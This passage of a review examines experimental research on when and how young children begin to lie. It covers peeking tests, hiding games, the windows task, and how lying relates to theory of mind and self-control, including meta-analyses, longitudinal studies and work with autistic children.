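Białecka-Pikul and colleagues find the usual interpretation of the test odd. Researchers can observe a lie only if a child is impulsive enough to peek, yet they credit the same child with enough self-control to conceal the peeking.

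The children in their study had been taking self-control tests since they were eighteen months old, and the results support part of this argument. At two, children who later resisted the box waited an average of 73 seconds for a crisp, while those who later peeked waited 47. At two and a half, the children played a game in which they had to press a button for a dog or a cat but not for a frog. Non-peekers held back on 3.5 of the five frog trials and peekers on 2.3.

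Early self-control predicted who would peek, but it did not help to predict which peekers would lie. Peekers who lied had waited 44 seconds at two, and those who confessed had waited 48. At two and a half, the two groups held back on about 2.4 and 2.5 frog trials. Children who had failed the waiting task at two had over six times the odds of peeking and lying, relative to obeying and saying so, and their odds of peeking and confessing were raised by almost exactly the same amount.

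This appears to contradict the findings of Evans and Lee, of Williams, and of Leduc that liars had better inhibitory control. But only 11 liars and 13 truth-tellers completed the frog task, so the researchers could have detected only a very large difference. Many of the children counted as liars were also the silent children whose coding is doubtful. If they were not lying, counting them as liars would hide a real difference.

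A child who peeks may still have enough self-control to lie. Resisting the toy requires waiting, and Evans and Lee found that waiting did not predict lying, so a child could be bad at waiting and still be reasonably good at lying. By the age of four, peeking may not indicate weaker self-control at all, because Evans, Xu and Lee found no difference in inhibitory control between peekers and non-peekers.

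The results for children who didn't peek are also mixed. Those who falsely confessed had waited less time at age two than those who truthfully said no (65 seconds against 82), as expected if saying yes is partly a failure of self-control. But the two groups did equally well on the frog task, which is more like the conflict task that predicted lying in Evans and Lee's experiment. A yes-bias could therefore explain that earlier result, but this has not been established.

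Only 35% of the Polish children peeked, compared with 80% or more elsewhere. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues suggest that children in Poland may be more inclined to follow social rules than children in North America, but no one has tried the same box in both places. The apparatus could account for much of the gap, since bending down to look through a slot takes more effort than glancing over one's shoulder. The Polish children also had 30 seconds to peek instead of a minute. Most of them had a parent in the room, which might have discouraged peeking, although the 77 children who stayed without a parent peeked about as often. Another 51 children refused to cooperate, so the final group may have been more compliant than two-and-a-half-year-olds in general.

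These differences make it risky to compare the Polish lying rate with anyone else's. They matter less when comparing peekers with non-peekers, since both groups had the same box and the same question. That comparison is weaker for another reason: the peekers were more impulsive, and among non-peekers, the more impulsive children were more likely to say yes. Impulsive children who hadn't peeked might therefore say "no" less than 48% of the time, and some of the 12 denials would then need another explanation, such as lying.

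### When denials exceed error

To show that children of a given age lie, researchers need to find more false denials than ordinary mistakes would produce. They have not found this in children aged two and a half. In Evans and Lee's experiment, 12 of the 42 peekers younger than 43 months (29%) denied peeking, fewer than the half expected if they had answered at random.

Over the next year, children become much better at answering yes-or-no questions. In the experiment by Ahern and colleagues, children aged between about three years seven months and four and a half correctly denied having a cow 82% of the time, compared with 48% in the younger group and 96% in the oldest group, aged up to five years seven months. False denials of peeking become more common over the same period, which a general decline in confusion cannot explain.

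Ahern and colleagues also divided the three-year-olds into three-month age bands to see when children became able to keep up a false claim. Children aged 3 years 1–3 months did no better than chance on any kind of question. Those aged 3 years 4–6 months reliably gave the winning answer to "Do you win?" and "Do you lose?" Those aged 3 years 7–9 months also did so for "Do you have a bird?" and "Do you have a fish?", which refer directly to the picture. Children succeeded on the open question, "What do you have?", just before their fourth birthday.

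Three years and seven months, or 43 months, is also the age at which denials jumped in Evans and Lee's experiment. If the ten peekers of that age had answered at random, the chance of nine or more saying "no" would have been about 1%. The agreement between the two experiments is encouraging because they used different tasks, and the children in one had permission to say something false. But the groups contained only ten and 14 children, so the exact month is unreliable. The 90% rate is probably too high as well, since most experiments with four-year-olds find 50–60%.

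Four-year-olds usually answer simple questions correctly, and the guitar experiment by Polak and Harris suggests that children who remember what they did rarely deny it by accident. So when 50–60% of the four-year-olds who peeked say "no", most of them are not simply making a mistake, even though guessing would produce a similar rate. On the present evidence, false denials become more common than mistakes alone would explain at around three and a half, and clearly so by four.

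Some children may lie earlier than this. If a few two-year-olds deliberately deny peeking while many others answer carelessly, we cannot detect them from the overall rate. Even if the older children are not answering by mistake, their intent remains unclear, because their "no" may express a wish, as Ahern and colleagues argue. Most of Evans and Lee's liars (76%) named the toy when the experimenter asked about it next, so they were not keeping very close track of what she was supposed to think.

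Białecka-Pikul and colleagues suggest timing the answers. If denials at two and a half are impulsive, peekers who say "no" should answer fastest, and children who truthfully say they didn't peek should take longest. A child who holds back the truth to say something else should need extra time.

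## Experiments in which a child must mislead a rival to win

In a hiding game, the child has done nothing wrong and has a prize to protect. The child knows which of two places holds a sticker or a sweet, and a rival who doesn't know comes looking for it. The child can keep the prize by sending the rival to the empty place. Children usually answer by pointing, so even those who speak little can play. The rival asks where the prize is, not a yes-or-no question, so a tendency to say yes cannot affect the answer.

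Every child in a hiding game gets a chance to deceive, whereas in a peeking test only children who peek have anything to deny. Experimenters can also repeat the game to see whether a child who keeps losing changes tactics. The results need careful interpretation because a child who points at random will send the rival the wrong way half the time, and a child may learn that pointing to the empty place wins prizes without considering what the rival believes.

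Psychologists borrowed the design from research on chimpanzees. In 1978, David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others, and researchers later tried to teach four of the animals to point deceptively. Berguno (2000), in *Interpersonal influences on young children's understanding of mind*, calls the results inconclusive, since only two of the four learned to deceive, and only after five months of intensive training.

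### False trails

One story in Wimmer and Perner's false-belief test resembled a hiding game. A boy called Maxi does not know that someone has moved his chocolate, and he decides to tell his greedy brother something completely wrong about where it is. According to Berguno, none of the children aged three to four answered both this story and the ordinary one correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Much of the case that children cannot deceive before the age of four rested on results like these.

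In *Small-scale deceit*, Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) watched 50 children aged two and a half to five play a board game instead of asking them about a story. A puppet hid treasure and left tracks leading to it, and the children could wipe away the tracks or lay new ones to an empty container. The researchers concluded that even the two-and-a-half-year-olds used a range of deceptive strategies, and that these depended on knowing that someone can be wrong.

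Wiping away tracks only keeps the rival ignorant, while a false trail gives the rival a reason to look in the wrong place. But a young child may lay a false trail just because making tracks is fun, so in 1991 Beate Sodian, Marjorie Taylor, Paul Harris and Josef Perner asked children to mislead one searcher and help another. Three-year-olds tended to lay misleading trails for both, while four-year-olds mostly laid them only for the rival. A three-year-old's false trail is therefore poor evidence of an intention to deceive unless the same child lays an accurate one for someone they want to help.

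The children in the board game might also have been unusually advanced. Hala (1989), in *Acting upon versus telling about false-beliefs*, gave 30 children aged three, three and a half, and four both the board game and a standard false-belief test. Even the youngest left misleading clues for their opponent and did well when asked what that opponent now believed, but they did poorly on the standard test. Either children understand false beliefs better when they have caused them, or the question about the opponent was easier to get right for some other reason.

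### Pointing to the wrong place

Sodian (1991), in *The development of deception in young children*, used a simpler game with children aged three to five. In the first two of three experiments, the children could mislead a competitor by pointing to the wrong place. Older children did this more often, while those younger than about three and a half consistently failed, even under very favourable conditions.

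Her third experiment compared deception with sabotage, meaning physically stopping the rival from getting the prize. Children aged three to four found sabotage much easier than pointing to the wrong place or telling a lie. They evidently wanted to keep the prize and understood that the rival would take it, but they had trouble misleading the rival about where it was. Sodian concluded that three-year-olds do not yet grasp false belief.

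Joan Peskin found a similar result in 1992 with a rival who always took whichever object the child claimed to want. Older children learned to name or point to something else, but most three-year-olds kept revealing what they wanted and losing it. These three-year-olds, too, would physically keep the rival away from the object.

Sabotage may also be easier because it takes less inhibitory control. To sabotage the rival, a child guards the right box, which it already cares about, but to deceive the rival it has to ignore that box and point to an empty one. Weak inhibitory control could therefore explain the gap between the two tasks, even in a child who understands that the rival can be fooled.

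### The windows task

James Russell and colleagues designed the windows task, also published in 1991, which shows this conflict clearly. Two boxes have windows that face only the child. One contains a chocolate and the other is empty. The child points to a box for an opponent to open and wins whatever is in the other one, so a child who points to the chocolate loses it to the opponent.

Most of the three-year-olds in the experiment pointed to the chocolate on every trial, but older children did not. This result is a problem for the idea that three-year-olds fail only because they don't understand false belief, because the game does not require that understanding. A child with no idea what the opponent thinks could still notice that pointing to the chocolate loses it, and point to the other box next time. A child who noticed this but could not stop pointing at what it wanted would behave as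 these three-year-olds did.

Other researchers then struggled to repeat the result. In *Strategic game playing in children through the windows task* (Samuels and colleagues, 1996), children did well on all five versions of the task, four with simplified instructions and one meant to reproduce the original wording. They also had little trouble in a second experiment meant to copy Russell's conditions exactly. Their success was unrelated to their scores on standard tests of theory of mind. If many three-year-olds can point away from a chocolate they want, an irresistible urge to point at it cannot be the general reason children that age fail to deceive.

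Simpson, Riggs and Simon (2004), in *What makes the windows task difficult for young children*, separated two demands of the task, working out the unstated rule "point to the empty box" and following it. They gave 40 children aged three and a half the standard task, a version that removed the need to work out the rule, and two versions of the day–night task. The children had difficulty working out the rule but little difficulty following it, and the researchers found little evidence that the standard task requires inhibition.

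Another experiment, *Choosing between two objects reduces 3-year-olds errors on a reverse-contingency test*, supports the same conclusion. Three-year-olds did better when the second place held a dull object instead of nothing. They kept this advantage after the researchers removed the dull object, which suggests that they had found a strategy they could keep using.

It is therefore unclear how much the windows task reveals about deception. Children can fail it because they haven't worked out the rule, and they can pass it by following the rule without thinking about the opponent's beliefs.

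### Pointing and other signals

Carlson, Moses and Hix (1998) made a more direct comparison in *The Role of Inhibitory Processes in Young Children's Difficulties with Deception*. The child always had to trick an opponent about where a prize was, but the amount of inhibitory control needed varied. In three studies, three-year-olds often deceived the opponent when they could use a misleading picture or marker, but had difficulty when they had to point with a finger.

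Children start pointing to show people where things are before they can talk, and they almost always do it truthfully. They have no such habit with a marker, so they have less of an impulse to suppress when they put one in the wrong place. A child who lacked the idea of false belief should fail with both, because both work by giving the opponent a false belief. Suzanne Hala, one of the researchers behind the board game, found the same difference with Russell in 2001. Three-year-olds could mislead an opponent with a marker but struggled to do so by pointing, even after a series of rounds in which they lost a reward each time they failed.

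Defenders of the missing-concept explanation can reasonably reply that a child can place a marker without any idea of what the opponent will believe. Heinrich and Liszkowski (2021), in *Three-year-olds' spontaneous lying in a novel interaction-based paradigm*, describe placing a marker as an associative strategy. A child may have learned that people go to marked boxes, and so mark the box where it wants the opponent to go.

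Young children may also find it hard to mislead by pointing because of how they respond to other people's points, rather than because they can't hold back their own finger. In a 1999 experiment by Couillard and Woodward, an adult misled children about where a reward was by either pointing to the wrong container or placing a marker on it. Children of all ages tested learned to look under the unmarked container. But when the adult pointed, those aged about three years and three months kept following the misleading point through ten trials, and older children did no better than chance. They may have been unable to resist following a point, or may have found it hard to conceive of a point as false. If the second explanation is right, children this age may not think of misleading someone else by pointing.

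### Missing concept or failed inhibition

The missing-concept explanation is least able to explain why children do better with a marker than with a finger, unless every success with a marker comes from association. It is also hard to reconcile with children who understand the beliefs they create in others.

Hala (1994), in *The role of personal involvement in accessing false-belief understanding*, followed up her earlier result with young three-year-olds who took part in the deception. In her first study, 40 children moved an object to hide it from another person. Afterwards, 87.5% correctly predicted that the person would look in the old place, and 70% said the person would think it was still there. In the second study, children replaced the usual contents of a familiar box with something surprising, and 81% predicted that another person would expect the usual contents. When 20 three-year-olds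 only watched an adult plan and carry out a deception, 40% answered correctly.

Hala then tested whether planning or acting made the difference. She assigned 60 children to plan and carry out a trick, to only plan it, or to watch. Those who only planned did about as well as those who did both (75% against 80% on where the person would look, and 70% in both groups on what the person would think). Both groups did better than the observers.

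These are high scores for children who usually fail the standard test, but wishful thinking could inflate them. A child who has just hidden something wants the other person to look in the wrong place, and may name that place when asked where the person will look. Children who only planned the trick had the same wish, while observers had less reason to care. Answers about what the person thinks are harder to explain this way, although a three-year-old may not clearly separate that question from the one about looking. Hala could have tested this by asking children to hide something from a person they wanted to succeed.

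Failed inhibition does not explain why three-year-olds laid false trails for people they were supposed to help, since nothing was pulling them towards a misleading answer. The failures to repeat Russell's result and the finding that children can follow the windows rule once they know it also weaken this explanation.

Heinrich and Liszkowski tried to avoid some of these problems by letting children intervene without being asked anything. They tested 82 German three-year-olds, with an average age of about three and a half. A host puppet put a sticker in one of two boxes and left. Then either a bear came to steal the sticker or a friendly frog came to help. The visitor approached slowly and looked around for about 16 seconds, giving children time to point before it asked where the sticker was. In two of the four rounds, the host had asked children beforehand what they would do when the visitor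 appeared.

| Share of children who… | With the bear (50 children) | With the frog (32 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformed the puppet at least once | 54% | 12.5% |
| Withheld the information at least once | 38% | 6% |
| Had said beforehand that they would misinform it | 20% | 3% |
| Had said beforehand that they would inform it | 0% | 31% |

The children misled the bear about half the time, as they would have by pointing at random, but they rarely misled the frog, so most of them were not simply confused about where the sticker was. This difference appeared in the first round, before they could have learned from the results. When the sticker was for the child, 60% misled the bear at least once, compared with 36% when it was for the host. These rates average 48% across the two groups of 25 children, but the paper gives an overall figure of 54%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

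In a practice round, the children had also seen the host trick the bear by pretending to put the sticker in a box, and then celebrate. Their deception was therefore less spontaneous than the paper's title suggests, although they still had to find a different way to mislead the bear, because the host had not pointed anywhere.

This experiment gives some support to both explanations. Children who passed a standard false-belief test were more likely to mislead the bear, while scores on a test of inhibitory control had no clear link to misleading it. However, the estimate of the false-belief effect is very imprecise, and Heinrich and Liszkowski accept that their inhibition task may have measured the wrong kind of control. The children's plans fit the inhibition account better, because none said beforehand that they would tell the bear where the sticker was, yet many did. They also took about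 five seconds longer to give the right answer to the bear than to the frog, as if they were reluctant to help but could not find an alternative in time.

The two explanations are compatible, and together they explain the results better than either does alone. At three and a half, many children seem to have a fragile grasp of how to mislead a person. They show it when the signal is unfamiliar or they have planned the trick themselves, but not when they have to come up with the idea of pointing to the wrong place while looking at a prize they want. The evidence for children of two and a half is much weaker, because it relies heavily on trails that children of this age may not have meant as deception. Researchers have since tested the explanations more directly by trying to teach children to deceive in hiding games.

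### Scruples about winning by deception

A child may also tell the rival the truth because misleading people seems wrong, even in a game. Researchers have often assumed that a game removes this concern, since everybody is trying to win. If it doesn't, some children they counted as unable to deceive may have been unwilling to. Hala and Russell found that children deceive less in front of an adult in authority, which makes this more plausible.

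Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of mutually beneficial and self-beneficial situations on the lying behavior*, varied who gained from the deception. Each of 96 Chinese children aged four and five played with a partner, another child who always had to choose whatever the first child pointed to. In four rounds only one of the two could win, and in another four both won if the partner chose wrong. Children misled their partner an average of 2.04 times out of four when only they would gain, and 2.67 times when both would.

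The researchers attribute the difference to the value that Chinese culture places on shared interests. A simpler explanation is that some children in the first game may have been sharing instead of being truthful, since an honest answer gave the prize to the partner. In the second game, honesty left both children with nothing. The paper also reports that both age groups deceived more often than chance in that game, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 2.04, almost exactly what random pointing would produce.

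Tan, Ding and Heyman (2026), in *The Permission Paradox*, tested for scruples more directly by telling some children that they were allowed to deceive. Across three studies of 279 Singaporean children aged 36 to 83 months, permission generally made deception less common, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

*Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a game in which each child chose ten stickers and hid them one at a time under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter asked where the sticker was and always lifted the cup the child pointed to. If it was empty, the child kept the sticker. After some practice rounds, the experimenter told one group, "Usually it is bad to give someone the wrong answer," then explained that this game's rules allowed right or wrong answers, so they could say whatever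 they wanted in order to win. The other group started the main game without hearing this.

- In Study 1, 63 children received permission and 61 did not. Those with permission deceived less. Exploratory analyses suggested that it made no difference to the three-year-olds, so the researchers left this age group out of the next study.
- In Study 2, with 99 children aged four to six, the planned analysis found no statistically significant difference. A further, exploratory analysis allowed for how often each child had deceived during practice, and in this analysis children with permission deceived less.
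- In Study 3, with 56 children aged five and six, the researchers committed themselves in advance to allowing for practice. Children with permission again deceived less.

Allowing for practice makes sense, because children practised before they heard about permission and differed in how often they deceived. But in Study 2 the researchers used this method only after their planned analysis gave no clear result, and trying several analyses raises the chance of finding a difference by luck. Study 3 removes that objection, though it is the smallest of the three. The effect is also modest, since both groups deceived the experimenter between 60% and 80% of the time, so permission did not stop most children from trying to win.

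Tan, Ding and Heyman conclude that children still think about right and wrong in games where deception is expected. The instruction may have prompted these thoughts, since it began with a reminder that wrong answers are usually bad. Children may also have suspected that the adult was secretly testing their honesty. Both explanations involve moral concerns, but neither shows that children in the other group, who heard no such reminder, told the truth for moral reasons.

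Hedrih raises a rival explanation that involves no morality. Winning a guessing game often means doing what the opponent does not expect. By mentioning wrong answers, the experimenter may have signalled to children that she expected one, and some may have pointed to the right cup as a double bluff. But a double bluff never worked, because she always lifted the cup they pointed to. Children had already seen her do this during practice, and any who tried the bluff would have lost a sticker immediately. If children were bluffing, the difference between the groups should shrink over the ten rounds as they learned that it failed, whereas a difference caused by scruples would probably last longer. Another useful test would be to have someone other than the opponent give permission, without saying that anything is bad.

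Neither explanation helps much with the three-year-olds the dispute was first about, since permission seemed to make no difference to them. The youngest children in Ahern and colleagues' bird-and-fish game also often failed even with permission. Some three-year-olds may still have scruples about misleading a rival, but these results give little reason to think that is why most of them lose.

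## How closely lying tracks theory of mind and self-control

Researchers can also learn what lying requires by comparing children of roughly the same age. If lying depends on theory of mind and self-control, children who do well on tests of those abilities should lie more often, or more skilfully, than children who do badly. They tend to, but the relationship is weaker than *Little Liars* (Lee, 2013) suggests when it describes lying as theory of mind in action.

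### First denials and later answers

Talwar and Lee gave children aged three to eight a peeking test along with tests of false belief and executive function. Children who falsely denied peeking tended to have better first-order false-belief understanding and inhibitory control. Those who then avoided giving themselves away tended to do better on second-order false belief. This makes sense, since to handle a follow-up question about the toy, a child has to work out what the adult now thinks the child knows.

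*Lying in the Elementary School Years* (Talwar, Gordon and Lee, 2007) had already reported a similar result in 172 children aged six to eleven. The experimenter asked the children not to look at the answer to a trivia question, and half of them looked. Children who better understood second-order belief kept their later answers more consistent with their denials. Polak and Harris, who ran the toy-guitar experiment, likewise found that children with higher first-order scores were more likely to deny a misdeed, but not more likely to feign ignorance afterwards.

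Evans and colleagues followed their cup experiment with another on 252 four-year-olds. Those with better theory of mind and inhibitory control were more likely to tell strategic lies, meaning lies that fitted the physical evidence the children had left behind.

Other researchers did not find these links. For example, Wang, Zhu and Wang reported in 2017 that false-belief scores did not predict which children in Hong Kong lied in a peeking test. With samples of about a hundred children, a weak link will show up in some experiments and not in others, so the pooled results are more informative than any single experiment.

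### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one estimate. Both meta-analyses on this subject report that estimate as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two measures are unrelated and 1 when one predicts the other perfectly.

Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children aged two to fourteen from 14 cultures. The overall correlation between theory of mind and lying was .23. They divided the research into four facets of lying:

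- understanding what a lie is
- lying when an experimenter prompts it
- lying spontaneously
- keeping a lie up

All four correlated with theory of mind. The link was strongest for keeping up a lie and weakest for spontaneous lies. It did not differ reliably between antisocial lies and prosocial ones (lies told for someone else's benefit), or between individualist and collectivist cultures.

Many children may be able to lie but prefer not to, which would explain the weak result for spontaneous lies. When an experimenter prompts a lie, the child loses some of the reasons to be honest, so the results depend more on ability. In a peeking test, the child also has to decide whether to lie at all, and the researcher often has only one answer from each child.

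Lee and Imuta also found that lying was more closely linked to first-order false belief than to second-order false belief. This seems at odds with the strong result for lie maintenance, which Talwar and Lee had tied to second-order belief in particular. Second-order tests may be noisier, because they use long stories and a child can fail by losing track of the plot. They are also mostly given to older children, who differ less in whether they lie. An average over all kinds of lying could therefore show a stronger link with first-order belief even if second-order belief matters more for maintaining a lie.

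Sai, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children*, also covered self-control. They combined 47 papers with 5,099 participants aged two to nineteen, and drew from them 74 estimates for theory of mind and 94 for executive function. Lying had a correlation of .17 with theory of mind and .13 with executive function. Executive function was significantly more closely related to keeping a lie up than to telling one.

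The two teams drew on much of the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lee and Imuta's figure for theory of mind may be higher partly because they included studies of whether children understand lies, which is a different skill from telling them.

### What a correlation of .23 means

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. For a correlation of .23, that share is about 5%, and the other 95% of the variation in children's lying reflects other factors or chance. The figures from Sai and colleagues give shares of about 3% for theory of mind and less than 2% for executive function.

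It may be easier to picture 100 children, half of whom pass a false-belief test and half of whom lie. A correlation of about .23 would divide them roughly like this:

| | Lied | Told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the false-belief test | 31 | 19 |
| Failed the false-belief test | 19 | 31 |

Out of 100 children, 19 lie despite failing the test, and another 19 pass it and tell the truth. A researcher who predicted lying from the test would be right for 62 of the 100, compared with 50 by tossing a coin.

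However, the true correlation is probably stronger than .23, because both tests are crude and random error in either one pulls the correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each set of scores were random error, a true correlation of .46 would appear as .23. Nobody knows how much error there is, but a few false-belief stories and one question about a toy are unlikely to measure anything very precisely.

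A correlation also can't be large when nearly all the children get the same result on one measure but not on the other. Only 10% of the children Zhao and colleagues tested at 46 months passed the false-belief task, while on average the children lied in a little under half the rounds of a hiding game. Suppose 45% of the children were liars. Even if every child who passed the false-belief task were a liar, the correlation would be only about .37, because most of the liars would still have failed the task.

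The child's family also seems to influence lying. In *Wang, Zhu and Wang's* Hong Kong sample, lying was related to how readily parents thought of their child as having thoughts and feelings. In a study of primary-school children, *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, those who felt more rejected by their parents lied more. A planning score from a theory-of-mind measure predicted how well the children lied, as judged by how well they avoided semantic leakage.

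### Following the same children over time

A correlation measured on a single day can't show which of two abilities came first, so Zhao and colleagues followed 97 Chinese children for about eight months, starting at an average age of 46 months. At each of three sessions, the children played ten rounds of a cup-and-sticker game much like the one researchers later used to study permission. They also answered five theory-of-mind questions, repeated strings of digits (a test of working memory), and responded to a hungry fish on a computer while ignoring the fish around it (a test of inhibitory control).

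Lying rose from an average of 4.6 rounds out of ten to 6.2 and then 8.4. To see what predicted the increase, the researchers used a cross-lagged model, which tests whether a child's score on one measure predicts a change in another by the next session, after allowing for the child's starting level. They also controlled for age and vocabulary.

| Earlier ability | Later lying | Standardised effect | *p* |
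|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding that other people want different things | First to second session | .23 | .012 |
| Understanding that others may not know what one knows (knowledge access) | Second to third session | .19 | .056 |
| Inhibitory control | Second to third session | .19 | .063 |

Only the effect of understanding desires is statistically significant by the usual standard of *p* below .05, and the other two are marginal. But the three effects are almost the same size, so the results are not good evidence that only understanding desires matters. False-belief understanding and working memory did not predict later lying.

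Zhao and colleagues suggest that children were more likely to mislead the experimenter once they understood that she wanted the stickers for herself. This is plausible, but 91% of the children passed the question about desires at the first session. The result therefore depends on about nine children who failed it, and they may have been behind in other ways or not paying attention.

The researchers also chose which paths to examine after looking at correlations in the same children. Seven abilities measured over three sessions gave 63 possible correlations with lying, and about three of these would be significant by chance alone. Nine were significant, but in two of them better understanding went with less lying, the opposite of the expected pattern. Some of the links are probably real, but it is hard to tell which.

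The failure to find an effect of false belief is easier to explain, because so few children passed the test in the first two sessions that scores varied little. Wang, Gao and Shao (2024), in *Earlier false belief understanding predicts later lie-telling behavior in preschool children*, used a similar game with 104 children in another Chinese city who were eight months older on average. They gave two kinds of first-order test and asked children to explain some of their answers, so the scores varied more. They also tested the children three times, four months apart.

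In this older group, false-belief scores did predict later lying. The standardised effect was .24 from the first session to the second and .26 from the second to the third, after the researchers controlled for age, family background, language and inhibitory control. Lying did not significantly predict later false-belief scores. Wang and colleagues concluded that theory of mind causes lying, not the reverse.

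Their simple correlations make the contrast look less sharp:

| Sessions compared | Earlier false belief with later lying | Earlier lying with later false belief |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | .23 | .11 |
| Second and third | .27 | .18 |
| First and third | .21 | .13 |

With about a hundred children, each of these figures could easily be off by .10. All three are higher in the middle column, which favours the researchers' view, but none of the gaps is large enough to be convincing alone. Children were also close to full marks on the first-order tests by the second session, so their scores had little room to rise even if lying did improve their understanding.

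Oddly, false-belief scores did not correlate significantly with lying on the same day (.07, .16 and .17 at the three sessions). Children may need time to put a new understanding to use, or the same-day correlations may be low by chance. The children also always did the false-belief tests right before the hiding game, and hearing stories about people who look in the wrong place could have given some of them the idea of sending the experimenter to the wrong cup.

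A third longitudinal study, published by Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman in 2019, first tested children at about four and a half and found that lying was unrelated to theory of mind or executive function, either then or two years later. Zhao and colleagues suggest that nearly all children can lie by that age, so differences in ability no longer determine who does. That can't be the whole explanation, because the children in Wang's study were about as old. The two-year gap may matter more, since a four-year-old who is a few months ahead will not necessarily still be ahead at six.

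Talwar, Lavoie and Crossman also found that children who lied to win something at four tended to do it again at six, but lies to cover up a misdeed were not consistent over time. If such lies, including denials after peeking, depend that much on the occasion, tests of ability won't predict them well.

### Separating theory of mind from self-control

Children with good self-control also tend to do well on false-belief tests, so it is hard to tell which of the two is connected with lying. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate correlation between false-belief understanding and executive function, which includes self-control. The correlation was similar across cultures and most tests of executive function. Early executive function predicted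 later false-belief understanding, but not the reverse.

Devine and Hughes think two common explanations for the link between self-control and theory of mind are both partly right. Self-control may help a child acquire the idea of false belief, because the child has to set aside their own view before considering someone else's. It may also help the child show what they already understand. To say that Maxi will look for his chocolate in the old place, a child has to hold back the answer "in the new place", where the child knows it is.

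In either case, a false-belief score is partly a measure of self-control, and this affects how to read the correlations with lying. Suppose the two abilities correlate at .4, and take the figures from Sai and colleagues of .17 for theory of mind and .13 for executive function. The correlation between theory of mind and lying among children with equal self-control would be

(.17 − .13 × .4) ÷ √((1 − .13²)(1 − .4²)) = .13.

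The same calculation for executive function, among children with equal theory of mind, gives .07. Together, the two abilities would account for about 3% of the variance in lying, hardly more than theory of mind alone. The figures come from different sets of studies, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests that much of the small correlation between self-control and lying may not be independent of theory of mind.

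Self-control may still matter. If it helps children understand false belief, and this understanding helps them lie, then self-control contributes to lying through theory of mind. An analysis that holds theory of mind constant would miss this indirect contribution.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the inhibitory-control tasks linked to lying in earlier experiments, including the fruit-picture task that Evans and Lee used, also require working memory or switching between rules. Their own fish task, meant to measure inhibition more narrowly, gave only a marginal result. Wang and colleagues used Simon Says, in which children must obey an instruction only if it begins with those words. Scores had no relation to lying at any session (−.06, −.01 and −.11), but did correlate with false-belief understanding at the first session (.24). So the link between false-belief understanding and later lying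 in that sample was not a by-product of inhibitory control, at least as Simon Says measures it.

Working memory seems to matter mainly for maintaining a lie. Zhao and colleagues cite two studies, from 2011 and 2015, in which it was associated with maintaining a lie but not with telling one. In a hiding game, the child can see both cups and has no earlier answer to remember, which may be why digit span predicted nothing there.

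### Autistic and non-autistic children

Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication. Many autistic children, though not all, have difficulty with false-belief tests. If lying depends on understanding other minds, autistic children should, on average, lie less often or less well.

*Lie-telling behavior in children with autism and its relation to false-belief understanding* describes a peeking test with 26 autistic children and 27 typically developing ones. About three quarters of the children peeked, with no significant difference between the groups. Of those who peeked, 96% of the typically developing children lied about it, compared with 72% of the autistic children, who were also worse at keeping up their lies. Across both groups, liars had higher false-belief scores than truth-tellers.

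These results are all in the expected direction, but the numbers are very small. If the percentages refer to children who peeked, they correspond to 22 out of 23 and 13 out of 18. Only six children told the truth, and five of them were autistic, so comparing liars with truth-tellers is almost the same as comparing a mixed group with an autistic one. Any difference between autistic and non-autistic children, such as in language or in how they react to an adult's disapproval, could produce the same result even if understanding of false belief played no part.

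Most of the autistic children who peeked (72%) lied about it, so whatever difficulty they had understanding other minds did not usually prevent a denial. Their trouble with follow-up questions fits the meta-analyses better, since theory of mind and self-control are both more closely tied to keeping up a lie than to the first denial.

Results from hiding games are similarly mixed. *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a review of deceptive communication in autism, describes a 1996 experiment by Yirmiya and colleagues in which autistic participants were less likely than others to try to deceive an opponent face to face. They also did worse on a false-belief test, which the researchers thought might explain the difference. But the experimenters had told everyone to deceive, so the result does not show how often autistic people would choose to deceive on their own.

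Another review, *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, found fourteen studies that related deception to theory of mind. Eight measured how well participants understood first-order false belief, and at least three of the eight found that those who understood it better also deceived more or better in games. In one, the correlation was .46, twice Lee and Imuta's average. But the review also describes 14 autistic adolescents and adults, six of whom deceived an opponent. Only two of those six could say where the opponent would now look. The other four may have worked out which move won without thinking about what the opponent believed, as a three-year-old might in the windows task.

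There may be more than one way to deceive successfully. *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations* notes that studies of autistic children only sometimes find a link between theory of mind and lying, and cites one study that linked their lying to working memory instead. In *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues, 2020), adults played a computerised game. Autistic players deceived less at first but learned faster, and overall they deceived as often as the other players. The researchers suspect that the autistic players consciously reasoned their way through the game. Adults have had years to develop such methods, so this is weak evidence about four-year-olds, but it is a reason not to treat a low theory-of-mind score as proof that someone can't deceive.

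### Cause and effect

Children get better at almost everything between two and fourteen, and this alone can create a correlation between lying and theory of mind. If age correlated at .5 with both, they would correlate with each other at .25 even if neither affected the other, which is slightly more than the average Lee and Imuta found. Zhao's and Wang's teams both dealt with this by controlling for age. Differences between children of the same age are harder to rule out, such as how much their families talk about what people think, or whether they have an older brother or sister to practise on.

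Lying could also improve theory of mind. A child who tries a lie finds out immediately whether the listener believed it, and may learn from this whether its mother could see the biscuit tin from where she was standing. Such experience would partly explain why children who lie score better on theory-of-mind tests. Ding and colleagues reported in 2018 that children who learned to deceive in a game then did better on these tests.

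The longitudinal studies don't support this idea, but they are too small to rule it out. Zhao and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. Children who lied more at the second session made less progress by the third in understanding how a person with a mistaken belief will feel. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that children who lied less may have been more concerned about the experimenter's disappointment at losing. The result could also be due to chance, and they say it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

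## Experiments that change what children can do or what they are taught

Researchers can test what causes lying by changing one thing and seeing whether lying changes too. Some have tried to improve children's understanding of other minds, or have had them play a game day after day that they could win only by deception. Others have changed what adults say or do, for instance by reading a child a story about honesty just before asking whether the child had peeked. The results also provide evidence on whether children learn that lying is wrong before or after they become good at it.

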